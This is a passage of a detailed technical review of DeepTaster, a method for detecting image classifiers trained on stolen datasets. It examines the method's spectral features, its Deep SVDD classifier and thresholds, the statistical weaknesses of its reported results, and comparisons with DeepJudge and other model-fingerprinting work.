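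The classifier's success does imply that spectra from the three datasets differ somehow. It leaves open which property of the datasets is responsible.

### Samples, distribution or format

A spectrum could reflect the particular images in the training set, the distribution they came from, or properties of their format such as resolution and colour. The company whose employee copied 50,000 photographs needs it to reflect the particular images, because a competitor who independently photographed similar objects would match the distribution, and one who saved unrelated pictures at the same size might match the format.

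Individual training images affect the boundary, but apparently only nearby. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, added adversarial perturbations to 100 of its training images and trained it a little longer. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations. It changed far less around a set of 1,000 unperturbed training images.

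When the protected dataset is MNIST or Tiny-ImageNet, every DeepTaster seed still comes from CIFAR-10, so the investigator never computes a gradient at a protected image. If the traces of individual images are local, DeepTaster is unlikely to find them this way, and whatever it detects is more likely to be a property of the whole dataset.

In the same paper, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measured margins around training images and around test images the network had never seen, and found only minimal differences. At least by this coarse measure, a network responds to the images it learned from much as it does to new images from the same source. The near-identical figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. A finer measurement might still detect individual training images, but none of these studies demonstrates that.

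Dataset format is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the benchmark datasets differ in several ways at once. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since DeepTaster distinguishes CIFAR-10 from MNIST and both have ten classes.

Colour is a more plausible clue. MNIST is greyscale, but the MNIST models had to accept colour photographs as seeds, so Park and colleagues probably copied each digit into all three colour channels. Identical channels produce identical weight updates in the network's first layer, so what that layer learns treats red, green and blue alike. The network's perturbations would then tend to have nearly the same spectrum in all three channels. A classifier could use this to recognise that the training images were grey without learning anything about digits. Nobody has tested whether it does, but training a model on greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 would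 be a simple way to find out.

### What enlarging the images does to the spectrum

Resolution is the incidental property whose effect on the spectrum is easiest to explain, since each benchmark's images presumably had to be enlarged by a different factor. An image w pixels wide can contain at most w/2 complete waves across its width. Smooth enlargement adds pixels but no finer waves, so all the original detail stays in a small square at the centre of the new spectrum.

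| Dataset | Original width in pixels | Enlargement | Most waves across the image | Share of the 224-pixel spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 8 times | 14 | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 7 times | 16 | 2.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 | 3.5 times | 32 | 8.2% |
| ImageNet | usually over 224 | none | 112 | 100% |

The frequencies outside each enlarged dataset's square contain almost nothing that could help a network tell the classes apart. By the argument about boundaries, the network should depend little on those frequencies, and its perturbations should have less energy there. The size of the square would then be visible in the perturbations' spectrum. If the enlargement repeated each pixel, it would also create sharp block edges, whose regular spacing would leave extra marks at multiples of 28, 32 or 64 waves.

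An experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues comes close to testing this. They removed the finer detail from CIFAR-10 by keeping only the coarsest 16 by 16 block of each image's 32 by 32 frequency components, which is roughly like enlarging a 16 by 16 pixel image to 32 by 32. Networks trained on these images became almost insensitive to the missing frequencies. So did a network already trained on the originals, after a few more passes through the filtered images.

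DeepTaster's poor results with 32-pixel inputs also fit the resolution hypothesis. At that size, CIFAR-10 images stay the same size, Tiny-ImageNet images are shrunk, and MNIST images grow by only four pixels, so all three datasets fill most or all of the spectrum. This leaves almost no resolution clue, and the method can barely tell models apart. Park and colleagues call the performance "almost indistinguishable". They think the smaller perturbation captures less of the dataset's characteristics, which is also possible.

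Maiya and colleagues were also concerned about image size, so they shrank the ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet images and trained new models on them. The models behaved much as before, which suggests that the contrast with CIFAR-10 comes from more than the number of pixels. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of enlarging images, because enlarging a photograph leaves most of its spectrum empty, while shrinking one leaves detail right up to the new pixel limit.

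DeepTaster's mistakes don't suggest that resolution alone explains the results, either. If it did, MNIST and CIFAR-10 should be the hardest pair to separate, since their squares are almost the same size. Yet the MNIST classifier accepted on average under 2% of the spectra from CIFAR-10 models and about 7% of those from ImageNet models, whose images had the most detail. These rates varied a lot between repetitions, so their ordering is weak evidence. FGSM also complicates the prediction, because taking the sign of the gradient turns smooth waves into square ones and, as Maiya and colleagues note, moves some low-frequency content into the high frequencies.

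The resolution hypothesis remains untested. One could test it by shrinking the images in every dataset to 28 pixels, enlarging them all to 224 in the same way, and retraining the models. If detection stayed as accurate, original resolution could not be the explanation.

### Familiar and unfamiliar seeds

The other possible confound is that every seed comes from CIFAR-10. The spectra might only show whether the seeds are familiar to a model. The labels could add a smaller difference, because apparently only the CIFAR-10 models use the seeds' true labels.

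The classifiers for the other two datasets are evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, in which only familiarity with CIFAR-10 matters. Park and colleagues found that MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet models have different spectra, even though neither were trained on CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifier accepted between 92% and 98% of the spectra from MNIST models, depending on the architecture, and at most 1.4% of those from Tiny-ImageNet models. The Tiny-ImageNet classifier accepted between 73% and 93% of the spectra from Tiny-ImageNet models and at most 7.4% of those from MNIST models.

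These results do not rule out a subtler form of the familiarity explanation, in which familiarity is a matter of degree. If spectra changed steadily with the distance between the seeds and the training images, a classifier could separate all three datasets by that distance alone. It would then have difficulty separating two datasets equally far from the seeds, such as two collections of street photographs.

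Nobody has tested this inference either. A simple check would be to repeat the experiment with seeds equally unlike every model's training data, such as random noise.

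## How the classifier reaches a verdict

The owner needs a rule for deciding whether a suspect model's spectra resemble those of the victim models. An ordinary classifier would learn this rule from labelled spectra of models that used the protected dataset and models that didn't. The owner can produce the first kind by training models on their own data, but the second kind could come from models trained on anything else, including X-rays, satellite photographs or a competitor's own pictures of the same animals. A classifier trained only to distinguish CIFAR-10 models from MNIST models could assign an X-ray model to either class.

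*One-class classification* trains without the second set. The classifier learns a single "normal" class and treats departures from it as anomalies. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out that it's reasonable to assume normal examples resemble one another, but that anomalies need not have anything in common. In DeepTaster the normal class consists of spectra from victim models, so a "normal" result is evidence that the suspect was trained on the stolen dataset.

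### Deep SVDD

Park and colleagues use a one-class method called deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018). The older, non-deep version draws the smallest sphere that encloses most of the examples. Deep SVDD also trains a neural network to move the examples close together. For training spectra x₁, …, xₙ, it chooses the network's weights W to minimise

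(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The network φ turns each spectrum into a short list of numbers, its position in a *feature space*. The point c is a fixed centre in that space, so the left-hand sum is the spectra's average squared distance from c. On the right, ‖Wₗ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in layer l, and the constant λ sets how strongly training discourages large weights. To bring all the spectra close to c, the network has to learn what they have in common and ignore how they differ, including differences between the three architectures that DeepTaster's training spectra come from.

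Once training has fixed the weights at W*, the score of a new spectrum x is its squared distance from the centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x; W*) − c‖²

Suppose the feature space has two dimensions and the centre is at (0.50, 0.20). A spectrum that lands at (0.53, 0.23) scores 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018, and one that lands at (0.56, 0.20) scores 0.0036. With a threshold of 0.0025, only the first is a match. Ruff and colleagues used 32 dimensions for digits and 128 for small photographs.

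The objective has a useless solution in which the network maps every input to c, so the average distance is zero and the classifier accepts everything. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse" and prove that several ordinary design choices allow it. One is to let training move the centre, since a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, and the centre can move to that output. Another is to include bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer, because a layer can then ignore its input and output a constant. Ruff and colleagues therefore leave out bias terms and, before minimising the objective, fix c at the average of the network's initial outputs for the training data. In their experiments, the network starts with weights learned in earlier training on a different task. *DeepTaster* doesn't report these settings for its classifier,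 though a fully collapsed one couldn't have separated the datasets.

Deep SVDD is not especially good at recognising photographs. Ruff and colleagues trained it on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and measured how often a random image from another class scored higher than a random image from the training class. The averages ranged from 51% for birds, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, to 76% for ships. On MNIST digits they ranged from 89% to nearly 100%. DeepTaster reports accuracies above 96% on spectra. The measures differ, but the spectra of different datasets are evidently much easier to separate than photographs of different classes. Either a strong signature of the dataset or a crude clue such as the original image size would explain this.

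### Setting the threshold

Park and colleagues train the classifier on 1,600 of the 1,888 spectra from each victim model. The three victim models, a ResNet18, a VGG16 and a DenseNet161, together provide 4,800 training spectra. The remaining 288 seeds are used to set the threshold and later to test suspect models.

Park and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of victim spectra that the classifier accepts and the share of benign spectra that it rejects. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because the benign models outnumber the victim models. Each threshold is set with nine models, three for each dataset, which give 864 victim spectra and 1,728 benign ones. A classifier that rejected every spectrum would have an ordinary accuracy of 67% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

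The best thresholds were 0.0025 for CIFAR-10, 0.0005 for MNIST and 0.003 for Tiny-ImageNet. They can't be compared with one another because each classifier's network measures distance on its own scale.

Balanced accuracy also served to choose the size of the training set. The figures per architecture in this table assume an even split.

| Training spectra | Per architecture | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
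| 2,400 | 800 | 97.28% |
| 4,800 | 1,600 | 98.50% |
| 7,200 | 2,400 | 96.28% |
| 9,600 | 3,200 | 96.82% |

Park and colleagues recommend training on 4,800 spectra, but accuracy rises, falls and rises again as the training set grows, so its size seems to make little difference within this range. The two largest sets require more than 1,888 spectra per architecture, and *DeepTaster* doesn't explain whether the extra ones came from new seeds or new models. If they came from the same three networks, they would give the classifier little information about how other networks behave.

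DeepTaster is not purely one-class, because its classifier trains only on victim models but its threshold depends on which benign models the owner happens to have. Suppose nearly all victim spectra score below 0.002 and nearly all spectra from MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet models score above 0.006. Any threshold between the two separates these models almost perfectly, so the owner's data gives no reason to prefer one. But if a model trained on someone else's animal photographs has spectra that score around 0.003, the verdict would be benign with a threshold of 0.0025 and stolen with a threshold of 0.004.

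Deep SVDD doesn't itself determine the threshold for a verdict. The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) describes comparing the score with "a selected threshold". Ruff and colleagues offer a variant that also learns the sphere's radius, with a setting ν that caps the share of training examples left outside. With ν = 0.05, at least 95% of the training spectra would fall inside, and the owner would need no benign models to set the boundary. But this limits only how many victim spectra the classifier misses, not how many innocent ones it accepts.

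*Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) uses a second set of training data to set Deep SVDD's threshold for a chosen probability of a false alarm. This works because the normal class is the background without a target, and the alarm goes off when something looks abnormal. DeepTaster's alarm goes off when a model looks normal, so to fix its false-alarm probability, the owner would need a representative sample of innocent models, which one-class classification was supposed to make unnecessary.

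### Counting the matches

With 288 held-out seeds, the 50% rule requires at least 145 matches, a theft image rate of 50.3%, for a verdict of theft. Exactly half, or 144 matches, is not enough.

For each spectrum, the classifier records only which side of the threshold the score falls on. If the first five seeds give scores of 0.0011, 0.0024, 0.0031, 0.0009 and 0.0140, the CIFAR-10 classifier records three matches and two misses. The two misses count the same, although 0.0031 is much closer to the threshold than 0.0140.

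According to *DeepTaster*, the 50% criterion keeps the decision simple and the assessment "unbiased", but it isn't statistically neutral. In the main experiment, benign models had average theft image rates of at most about 11%, and models trained on the protected dataset averaged at least 73%. A cut-off at 30% or 60% would have separated these averages just as well. The best cut-off depends on how often individual models stray from the average and on how much worse a false accusation is than a missed theft. Park and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed 50% with a more customised criterion in future.

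### Why 288 images are not 288 witnesses

If each spectrum from an innocent model had a 10% chance of matching, independently of the others, about 29 of the 288 would match on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority would take at least 145 matches, which is more than 20 standard deviations above that average and would practically never happen by chance.

The calculation fails because the spectra aren't independent. All 288 come from gradients that pass through the same weights. If a network's first layer ends up unusually sensitive to fine detail, this affects its perturbations for every seed, so testing more seeds adds little new evidence.

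If the 288 spectra were independent, the theft image rate would vary between repetitions with a standard deviation of at most 2.9 percentage points. DeepTaster often reports standard deviations many times larger. For benign ResNet18 models trained on MNIST, the CIFAR-10 classifier's rate averaged 9% with a standard deviation of 16 points. For models trained on CIFAR-10 plus five extra classes, one rate averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 36 points.

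These figures give an effective number of independent spectra. A share p estimated from n independent spectra has variance p(1 − p)/n, so n is p(1 − p) divided by the observed variance, which is about 3 for the MNIST models and between 1 and 2 for the models with extra classes. Ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and some of the variation might come from differences in the classifier, but neither could explain a gap this large.

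Park and colleagues attribute the high standard deviations to the small number of repetitions and to a few failed runs with very low rates. Having few repetitions makes a standard deviation less certain, but doesn't generally make it larger. Excluding the failed runs reduces the standard deviation for the scenario with extra classes from 28 points to 13, which is still more than four times the maximum for independent spectra, but it also removes cases that an estimate of reliability should include.

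Each model should therefore count as one piece of evidence. An owner who wanted to know how often the 50% rule accuses innocent models would have to apply it to many separately trained benign models and count the errors. The CIFAR-10 classifier made no errors in 90 such tests, which covered three other datasets and three architectures, with ten repetitions of each combination. If the tests were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit would apply only to models like those tested, not to a model trained on photographs similar to CIFAR-10's.

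The classifier's verdict of theft comes with no stated probability of error. Du and colleagues find the same gap across dataset auditing, where researchers mainly report accuracy. They call for formal guarantees because these are critical in legal contexts.

### The same seeds for tuning and testing

Park and colleagues use the 288 held-out seeds twice, first to choose the threshold and then to test suspects. This makes the published accuracy less trustworthy, because the threshold may suit the quirks of those seeds. The effect is probably small, since the threshold is a single number, which is hard to overfit. The reuse does no harm in an actual investigation, where the owner fixes the threshold before seeing the suspect model.

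Reusing the same models, or the same kinds of models, is a more serious concern. *DeepTaster* says in its general description that separate victim models are set aside for choosing the threshold, but for the experiments it mentions only a split of the images. If the same victim models supplied both parts, the balanced accuracy of 98.50% was measured on networks that the classifier had already seen. The average rates over ten repetitions of the main CIFAR-10 experiment imply a balanced accuracy of only about 93% on the same three datasets. Reusing models could explain the difference, but so could ordinary variation between runs.

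The benign models in the main tests were also mostly trained on the datasets that helped to set the thresholds. ImageNet models are the exception, so they make a fairer test. The MNIST classifier accepted more spectra from ImageNet models than from the other benign models, but the CIFAR-10 classifier did not. An owner could avoid both problems by using three separate groups of models: one to train the classifier, one to set the threshold, and one to measure the errors.

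### Earlier classifiers of models

Meta-classifiers are much older than DeepTaster. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) trained models on datasets with and without some property and wrote out each model's parameters as rows of numbers. They then trained a second classifier on these rows to tell the two groups apart. The method could identify, for example, the accent of the speakers in a speech recogniser's training data. Each model supplied several rows with the same label, much as each victim model supplies 1,600 spectra in DeepTaster. The datasets were deliberately lopsided, which made the task easier, and the aim was to learn about a dataset as a whole, not to identify its members.

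In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh and colleagues used a model's responses instead of its parameters. They trained 10,000 small digit classifiers, which took 40 days on one graphics processor, and discarded the inaccurate ones. Their "classifier of classifiers" sent 100 digit images to a model, which returned ten probabilities for each. From these 1,000 numbers, the classifier predicted twelve facts about the model, including its number of layers, training algorithm and training data.

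Each model was trained on one of seven datasets: all of MNIST, one of two halves, or one of four quarters. The meta-classifier identified the right one 90.0% of the time, and 95.6% when it also learned which images to send to the model. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time, and a meta-classifier that could determine only the size of the training set would average 43%. The quarters have the same format, resolution and classes, so the meta-classifier cannot have used these to tell them apart, though it might have used differences in handwriting. This is better evidence than anything in *DeepTaster* that a model's behaviour can reveal which part of a collection it was trained on.

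A dataset owner would struggle to reproduce the conditions under which Oh and colleagues trained their meta-classifier. They used 5,000 models, with examples for every possible answer, and accuracy was still rising at that number, whereas DeepTaster's 4,800 training spectra seem to come from just three models. A company investigating a competitor can't train thousands of models on every dataset the competitor might have used legitimately. The meta-classifier also needed detailed outputs. When models returned only their top answer, its accuracy at identifying the training set fell to 30.7%.

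Oh and colleagues trained their example models on the same data as the models they investigated. *DREAM* (2024) removes that requirement by looking for features of a model's outputs that stay the same whatever the dataset. It aims to recover the model's architecture from these features, whereas DeepTaster tries to identify the dataset regardless of architecture.

### Learning the probes as well

DeepTaster computes its perturbations by a fixed recipe and trains only the classifier that evaluates them. *MetaV* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a set of inputs, called probes, together with a neural network, called a verifier, that evaluates a suspect's responses to all the probes at once. Training uses altered copies of the protected model as positive examples and independent models as negative ones. When the protected model was a skin cancer classifier, the method sorted all 70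 suspects correctly. It needs only a suspect's outputs, and it also works for models that aren't classifiers.

A large verifier needs many example models, however. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGuard*, give each probe its own tiny verifier instead. The verifier multiplies each number in the model's response by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The overall score is the average over all N probes:

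s = (1/N) Σₘ vₘ(f(xₘ))

Here f is the suspect model, xₘ is a probe and vₘ is its verifier. If three probes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the suspect counts as a copy. A probe that narrowly fails to match raises the average more than one that fails by a lot, whereas DeepTaster's count is the same for both.

LiteGuard trains each pair of probe and verifier separately, so it has far fewer numbers to adjust at once. For colour images 32 pixels square and 100 classes, a pair has 3,172 trainable numbers, whereas MetaV's 100 probes have 307,200, not counting the verifier. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on image classifiers, using only one trained model of each kind as examples. LiteGuard also used snapshots saved while those models were training. It gave a random copy a higher score than a random independent model 94% of the time, against 68%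 for MetaV. When groups of 50 probes shared a verifier, LiteGuard's figure fell to 85%. DeepTaster also learns from very few models, so a simpler classifier might suit it too.

LiteGuard can't replace DeepTaster for detecting stolen datasets in its current form because, like other tests for stolen models, it treats as innocent any model trained independently on the same dataset. In principle, an owner could label models of many designs trained on the protected dataset as positive examples and models trained on other data as negative ones. The investigator would then need only the suspect model's outputs. But the owner would again have to decide which innocent models to include, and *LiteGuard* doesn't test such a version.

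Yang and colleagues are also more cautious than Park and colleagues about what a positive result means. They describe fingerprinting as a screening tool that produces preliminary evidence, which further tests or a formal third-party review should follow. They address false positives with a stricter threshold, which misses more copies. An owner could raise DeepTaster's 50% criterion for the same reason.

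### Running time

*DeepTaster* reports 668 seconds to generate the adversarial DFT images, 767 seconds to train the classifier and 10 seconds to verify a suspect. The total is about 24 minutes, compared with 32 for DeepJudge. The owner generates the victim models' images and trains the classifier only once, so testing further suspects takes little time.

Checking a suspect model probably takes longer than 10 seconds. That figure works out to 0.03 seconds for each of the 288 images, about a tenth of the time needed to compute one adversarial DFT image, so it seems to cover only the scoring. Computing the suspect's 288 images would take roughly another 100 seconds. Similarly, the 668 seconds match the time needed for the 1,888 images of one victim model, so three victim models would need over half an hour.

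Park and colleagues hope to bring verification below one second by testing only a few images. Because a model's spectra are strongly correlated, this might reduce reliability only slightly. With 30 independent images, the random choice of seeds would add a standard deviation of at most 9 points, less than the 16 or 36 points by which rates already varied between repetitions. The time saved would be better spent on training more victim and benign models, which none of the reported times include.

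## Results on image benchmarks

Park and colleagues tested DeepTaster in all eight theft scenarios, usually with CIFAR-10 as the protected dataset, and ran each experiment ten times. They report the theft image rate, which describes a single suspect model, and the *copy detection rate*, the share of repeated experiments with a correct final verdict. If nine of ten stolen models have theft image rates above 50%, the copy detection rate is 90%.

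| Scenario | Copy detection rate for stolen models |
|---|---|
| Multi-architecture | 100% for each of the three datasets |
| Data augmentation | 80 to 90% |
| Model retraining | 40% with a tenth of CIFAR-10, 90% with nine tenths |
| Transfer learning from a pretrained model | Up to 100% |
| Transfer learning | Up to 100% |
| Model fine-tuning | 100% |
| Model pruning | 100% |
| Data augmentation with transfer learning | 100% |

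The last five rows use the counts in the *DeepTaster* slides. The two transfer learning rows are marked "up to" because their counts match the favourable rows of longer tables in the paper.

### Training from scratch on stolen data

The method was built for the multi-architecture scenario. The owner trained the classifier using victim models with three designs, and the suspects were new models with the same designs. The method classified every suspect correctly. Average theft image rates were between 73% and 98% for stolen models and at most 11% for benign ones.

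The classifier detected all 90 stolen models, which covered three datasets and three architectures with ten repetitions of each combination. By the same calculation as for the 90 benign models, the true miss rate for similar models could still be as high as 3.3%. This bound may not hold for other architectures, because the classifier had already seen spectra from all three, and the slides list unseen architectures as a limitation.

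In the data augmentation scenario, the thief mixes the stolen images with others. The experiments add new classes to CIFAR-10, so a suspect model might recognise fifteen kinds of object instead of ten. DeepTaster caught 80 to 90% of these models. In one group of them, the theft image rates averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Eight models at 95% and two at 5%, for example, would produce this average and spread.

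If the real results looked like that, the failures were far below the 50% criterion, and lowering it to 40% wouldn't catch a model at 5%. The owner would have to find out why a few models trained on the stolen data have quite different spectra from the rest.

### Stealing a part of the dataset

DeepTaster detected 40% of suspect models trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 (about 5,000 images) and 90% of those trained on nine tenths. The trend is plausible, but four successes in ten against nine in ten is weak evidence for it. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time. On MNIST, detection declined less when models were trained on a smaller share of the data.

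This result helps show what DeepTaster's classifier has learned to recognise. A tenth of CIFAR-10 has the same ten classes, image size and colours as the whole dataset. If a match depended only on such properties, a tenth should have been enough. It wasn't, so properties such as the images' original resolution can't fully explain DeepTaster's success.

A network trained on 5,000 photographs is a worse classifier than one trained on 50,000, and its decision boundaries may differ for that reason alone. An owner would prefer to attribute the difference to the suspect having learned from fewer of the protected images. The MNIST results fit the explanation based on classifier quality, since networks can learn to read digits from relatively few examples.

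A further experiment could test whether the low detection rate came from the size of the training set or from the number of stolen images. The researchers could add honestly collected photographs of the same ten classes to the stolen tenth until the training set was back to full size, then repeat the test. If detection recovered, the size of the training set would explain the low rate. That would weaken the owner's case, because the honest photographs would have helped to produce the match.

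### Starting from a trained model

In the other five scenarios, the suspect model starts from pretrained weights. DeepTaster flagged all ten models made by adapting someone else's pretrained model to the stolen data. People often build image classifiers this way, so a method that missed such models would have little practical use.

It also flagged all ten models in the transfer learning scenario, which is more surprising because the protected dataset can influence those models only through the stolen weights. The slides report theft image rates above 50% in all the transfer learning cases.

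The two results are a little hard to reconcile. In one scenario, the model trains on the protected dataset second, and the dataset's pattern is detectable despite what remains of the earlier training. In the other, the model trains on it first, and the pattern survives the later training. Both can be true if a model retains traces of several datasets, or if the thief's later training was too light to change much. A simple check would be to train a classifier for each dataset and test the same suspect model with both. If both accepted it, the owner would know that a match doesn't show when the model learned from the protected data, or how much.

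Fine-tuning should be the easiest case to detect, since the thief continues training the owner's weights on the owner's images. DeepTaster detected all ten fine-tuned models and all ten models in the combined scenario, which mixes data augmentation with transfer learning. It also detected all ten pruned models, although those models had other problems.

### What ten runs can establish

A test that misses a quarter of all stolen models still has a 5.6% chance of catching ten in a row (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten runs are therefore compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%, and nine successes with a rate of up to 39%. These limits assume that the ten models are a fair sample of what a thief might build, but the models in the experiments share a training recipe.

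Most of the 100% figures in the table are much less precise than they look. The multi-architecture result is the exception because it combines nine groups of ten.

The ten innocent MNIST models had rates averaging 9%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Since no rate can be below zero, at least one model must have had a rate above 30%. The verdict on that model was still correct, but its margin was far smaller than the average suggests, even though a model trained on handwritten digits should be about as easy to distinguish from a CIFAR-10 model as any the owner will meet.

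*DeepTaster* reports averages and standard deviations, but it would have been more useful if it had also listed all ten rates for each group. Readers could then see whether the failures were isolated, whether they came from one architecture, and how close the innocent models came to 50%.

### Models that nobody would buy

The threat model assumes that a stolen model is accurate enough to sell, but many of the models in the experiments were not. The ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 was 74% accurate, and the Tiny-ImageNet models were between 33% and 39% accurate.

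The difficulty of the task, which has 200 classes, partly explains the Tiny-ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is harder to justify, because Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% with a ResNet-20 that was trained on half of the training images. That model had only about 274,000 parameters, and a standard ResNet18 has roughly forty times as many.

Theft image rates for stolen models were highest on MNIST, which almost any network learns well, and lower on Tiny-ImageNet, where the models performed worst. Better training might therefore make the spectra of stolen models more consistent, so weak models don't necessarily make the test look better than it is.

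But the datasets differ in many other ways. Nobody has repeated the experiments with models trained to a commercial standard, so the published rates are best read as applying only to weak models.

Pruning violates the assumption more clearly. The pruned models had accuracies of 63%, 43% and 21%, and the last is close to useless, since random guessing among ten classes scores 10%. A thief who prunes a model normally retrains it afterwards to repair the damage, and an owner should worry about these retrained models. Chen and colleagues removed the smallest 60% of the weights from their CIFAR-10 model and retrained the rest on a small amount of data, and the model still had an accuracy of 81%.

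DeepTaster would probably detect such a model too, since repairing it amounts to fine-tuning, and all ten fine-tuned models were detected. The damaged models were all less accurate than the 74% baseline, yet the classifier still recognised pruned models, so low accuracy alone evidently needn't destroy the match. This counts somewhat against the idea that models trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 went undetected just because they were poor classifiers. But pruning a network that learned from the full dataset is quite different from training one on a tenth of it.

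### How DeepJudge measures a copy

Park and colleagues compare their method with DeepJudge, using the four distances DeepJudge calculates when the investigator can inspect the internals of both models. To make test inputs, DeepJudge alters images until a chosen neuron in the victim model produces an unusually high output. It then feeds the same images to the suspect model and compares the two networks at matching positions.

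- *Neuron output distance* is the average difference between the outputs of one neuron in the victim model and the corresponding neuron in the suspect.
- *Neuron activation distance* records only whether each of the two neurons is on or off, and measures how often they disagree.
- *Layer output distance* treats the outputs of a whole layer as one list of numbers and measures the straight-line distance between the two lists.
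- *Layer activation distance* averages the neuron activation distance over all the neurons in a layer.

If a neuron outputs 4 and 6 on two inputs in the victim model, and 3.9 and 6.1 in the suspect model, the neuron output distance is 0.1. If the suspect's outputs were 1 and 2, the distance would be 3.5. For each kind of distance, DeepJudge estimates a lower limit for innocent models and multiplies it by 0.6 to get a threshold.

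Chen and colleagues measured these distances for CIFAR-10 models. The activation distances appear to be percentages.

| Suspect model | Neuron output | Neuron activation | Layer output | Layer activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model, fine-tuned in all layers | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Victim model, adapted to photographs of house numbers | 0.85 | 1.08 | 2.58 | 0.64 |
| Independent model, same training data | 3.09 | 10.94 | 11.85 | 5.41 |
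| Independent model, other half of the data | 3.21 | 11.09 | 12.60 | 5.37 |
| Threshold | 1.79 | 6.14 | 6.89 | 3.01 |

In the two rows for independent models, all four distances are nearly the same whether or not the model shared the victim's training data, and the small gaps are well within the variation between runs. This makes sense because the method compares neurons by position. Two networks that start from different random numbers may learn similar features, but there is no reason to expect the fortieth neuron in each to respond to the same feature.

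DeepJudge thus detects networks derived from the victim's weights very well, but it is almost insensitive to the dataset. Any method that responds to the dataset at all should be better at detecting stolen data.

### The comparison with DeepJudge

The *DeepTaster* slides give the number of correct verdicts out of ten for each kind of suspect. The second column here shows whether the thief started from the victim's weights.

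| Suspect model | Victim's weights? | DeepJudge | DeepTaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 model, no further changes | Not specified | 10 | 10 |
| Data augmentation | No | 4 | 9 |
| Model retraining | No | 1 | 9 |
| Transfer learning from a pretrained model | No | 0 | 10 |
| Transfer learning | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Model fine-tuning | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Model pruning | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Data augmentation with transfer learning | Yes | 10 | 10 |

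DeepJudge also cleared 49 of 50 benign models and DeepTaster cleared all 50, though 40 of the 50 were MNIST models.

The slides describe DeepJudge as failing in four scenarios. In three of them, the suspect model contains nothing from the victim model, so by Chen and colleagues' definition, DeepJudge was right to classify 25 models as not copies and wrong to classify five as stolen. These results don't show that DeepJudge is bad at detecting copied models, but a dataset owner needs to catch all 30 of these models and would be wrong to rely on DeepJudge for that.

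The two papers disagree about transfer learning, the only failure that counts under both definitions. Chen and colleagues took a ten-class CIFAR-10 model, replaced its last layer, and trained all the layers on five classes of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. All four distances stayed well below their thresholds, as the earlier table shows, and DeepJudge separated the stolen models from the innocent ones perfectly. In the DeepTaster experiments, DeepJudge detected none of the ten stolen models.

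The amount of data used for the adaptation is not an obvious explanation, because Chen and colleagues found similar distances when they used much more. The choice of layer could matter more, since early layers change least during further training and DeepJudge works better when the investigator compares those. The new dataset, the architecture or a higher learning rate could also be responsible.

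DeepJudge detected all ten models when the thief combined transfer learning with data augmentation, but none when the thief used transfer learning alone. This is surprising because adding data augmentation shouldn't make a stolen model easier to detect. One possible reason is that the thief in the combined scenario also has the protected dataset, so the later training may have stayed closer to the original task.

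### Thresholds, favourable rows and changing claims

The abstract of the first version of *DeepTaster*, from November 2022, reported balanced accuracies of 94.95% for DeepTaster and 61.11% for DeepJudge. That version used DeepJudge's published thresholds, which Chen and colleagues had calculated for a ResNet-20 and for LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. DeepTaster's experiments use other architectures, and the right threshold depends heavily on the victim model. For layer output distance, Chen and colleagues used thresholds of 1.03 for their MNIST model, 6.89 for CIFAR-10 and 20.74 for ImageNet. Reusing the published thresholds could easily have made DeepJudge look worse than it is.

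The revised version of January 2024 instead favors DeepJudge, because Park and colleagues chose its thresholds by looking at the test results, which no real investigator could do. DeepJudge's rates of 40%, 10%, 0% and 0% in the four scenarios therefore overstate how well it would perform in practice. The counts in the slides give a balanced accuracy of about 77% for DeepJudge and 99% for DeepTaster.

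DeepTaster's own figures in the comparison are flattering for a different reason. The paper tests several versions of some scenarios, and the comparison uses those with higher detection rates. For model retraining, it uses the 90% detection rate for suspects trained on nine tenths of CIFAR-10, not the 40% for those trained on a tenth. With the lowest rates for retraining and data augmentation, DeepTaster would have caught 72 of the 80 stolen models instead of 78, and its balanced accuracy would be 95%. It would still be well ahead, but by a smaller margin.

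The most important comparison for a dataset's owner would be on suspect models with a different architecture, but published accounts of it conflict. The current arXiv abstract of *DeepTaster* says that DeepJudge "failed to detect any of the cases". The conference abstract reports that DeepJudge detected the theft of Tiny-ImageNet but missed CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In the body of the arXiv paper, however, Park and colleagues leave DeepJudge out of this scenario because its design rules out such models.

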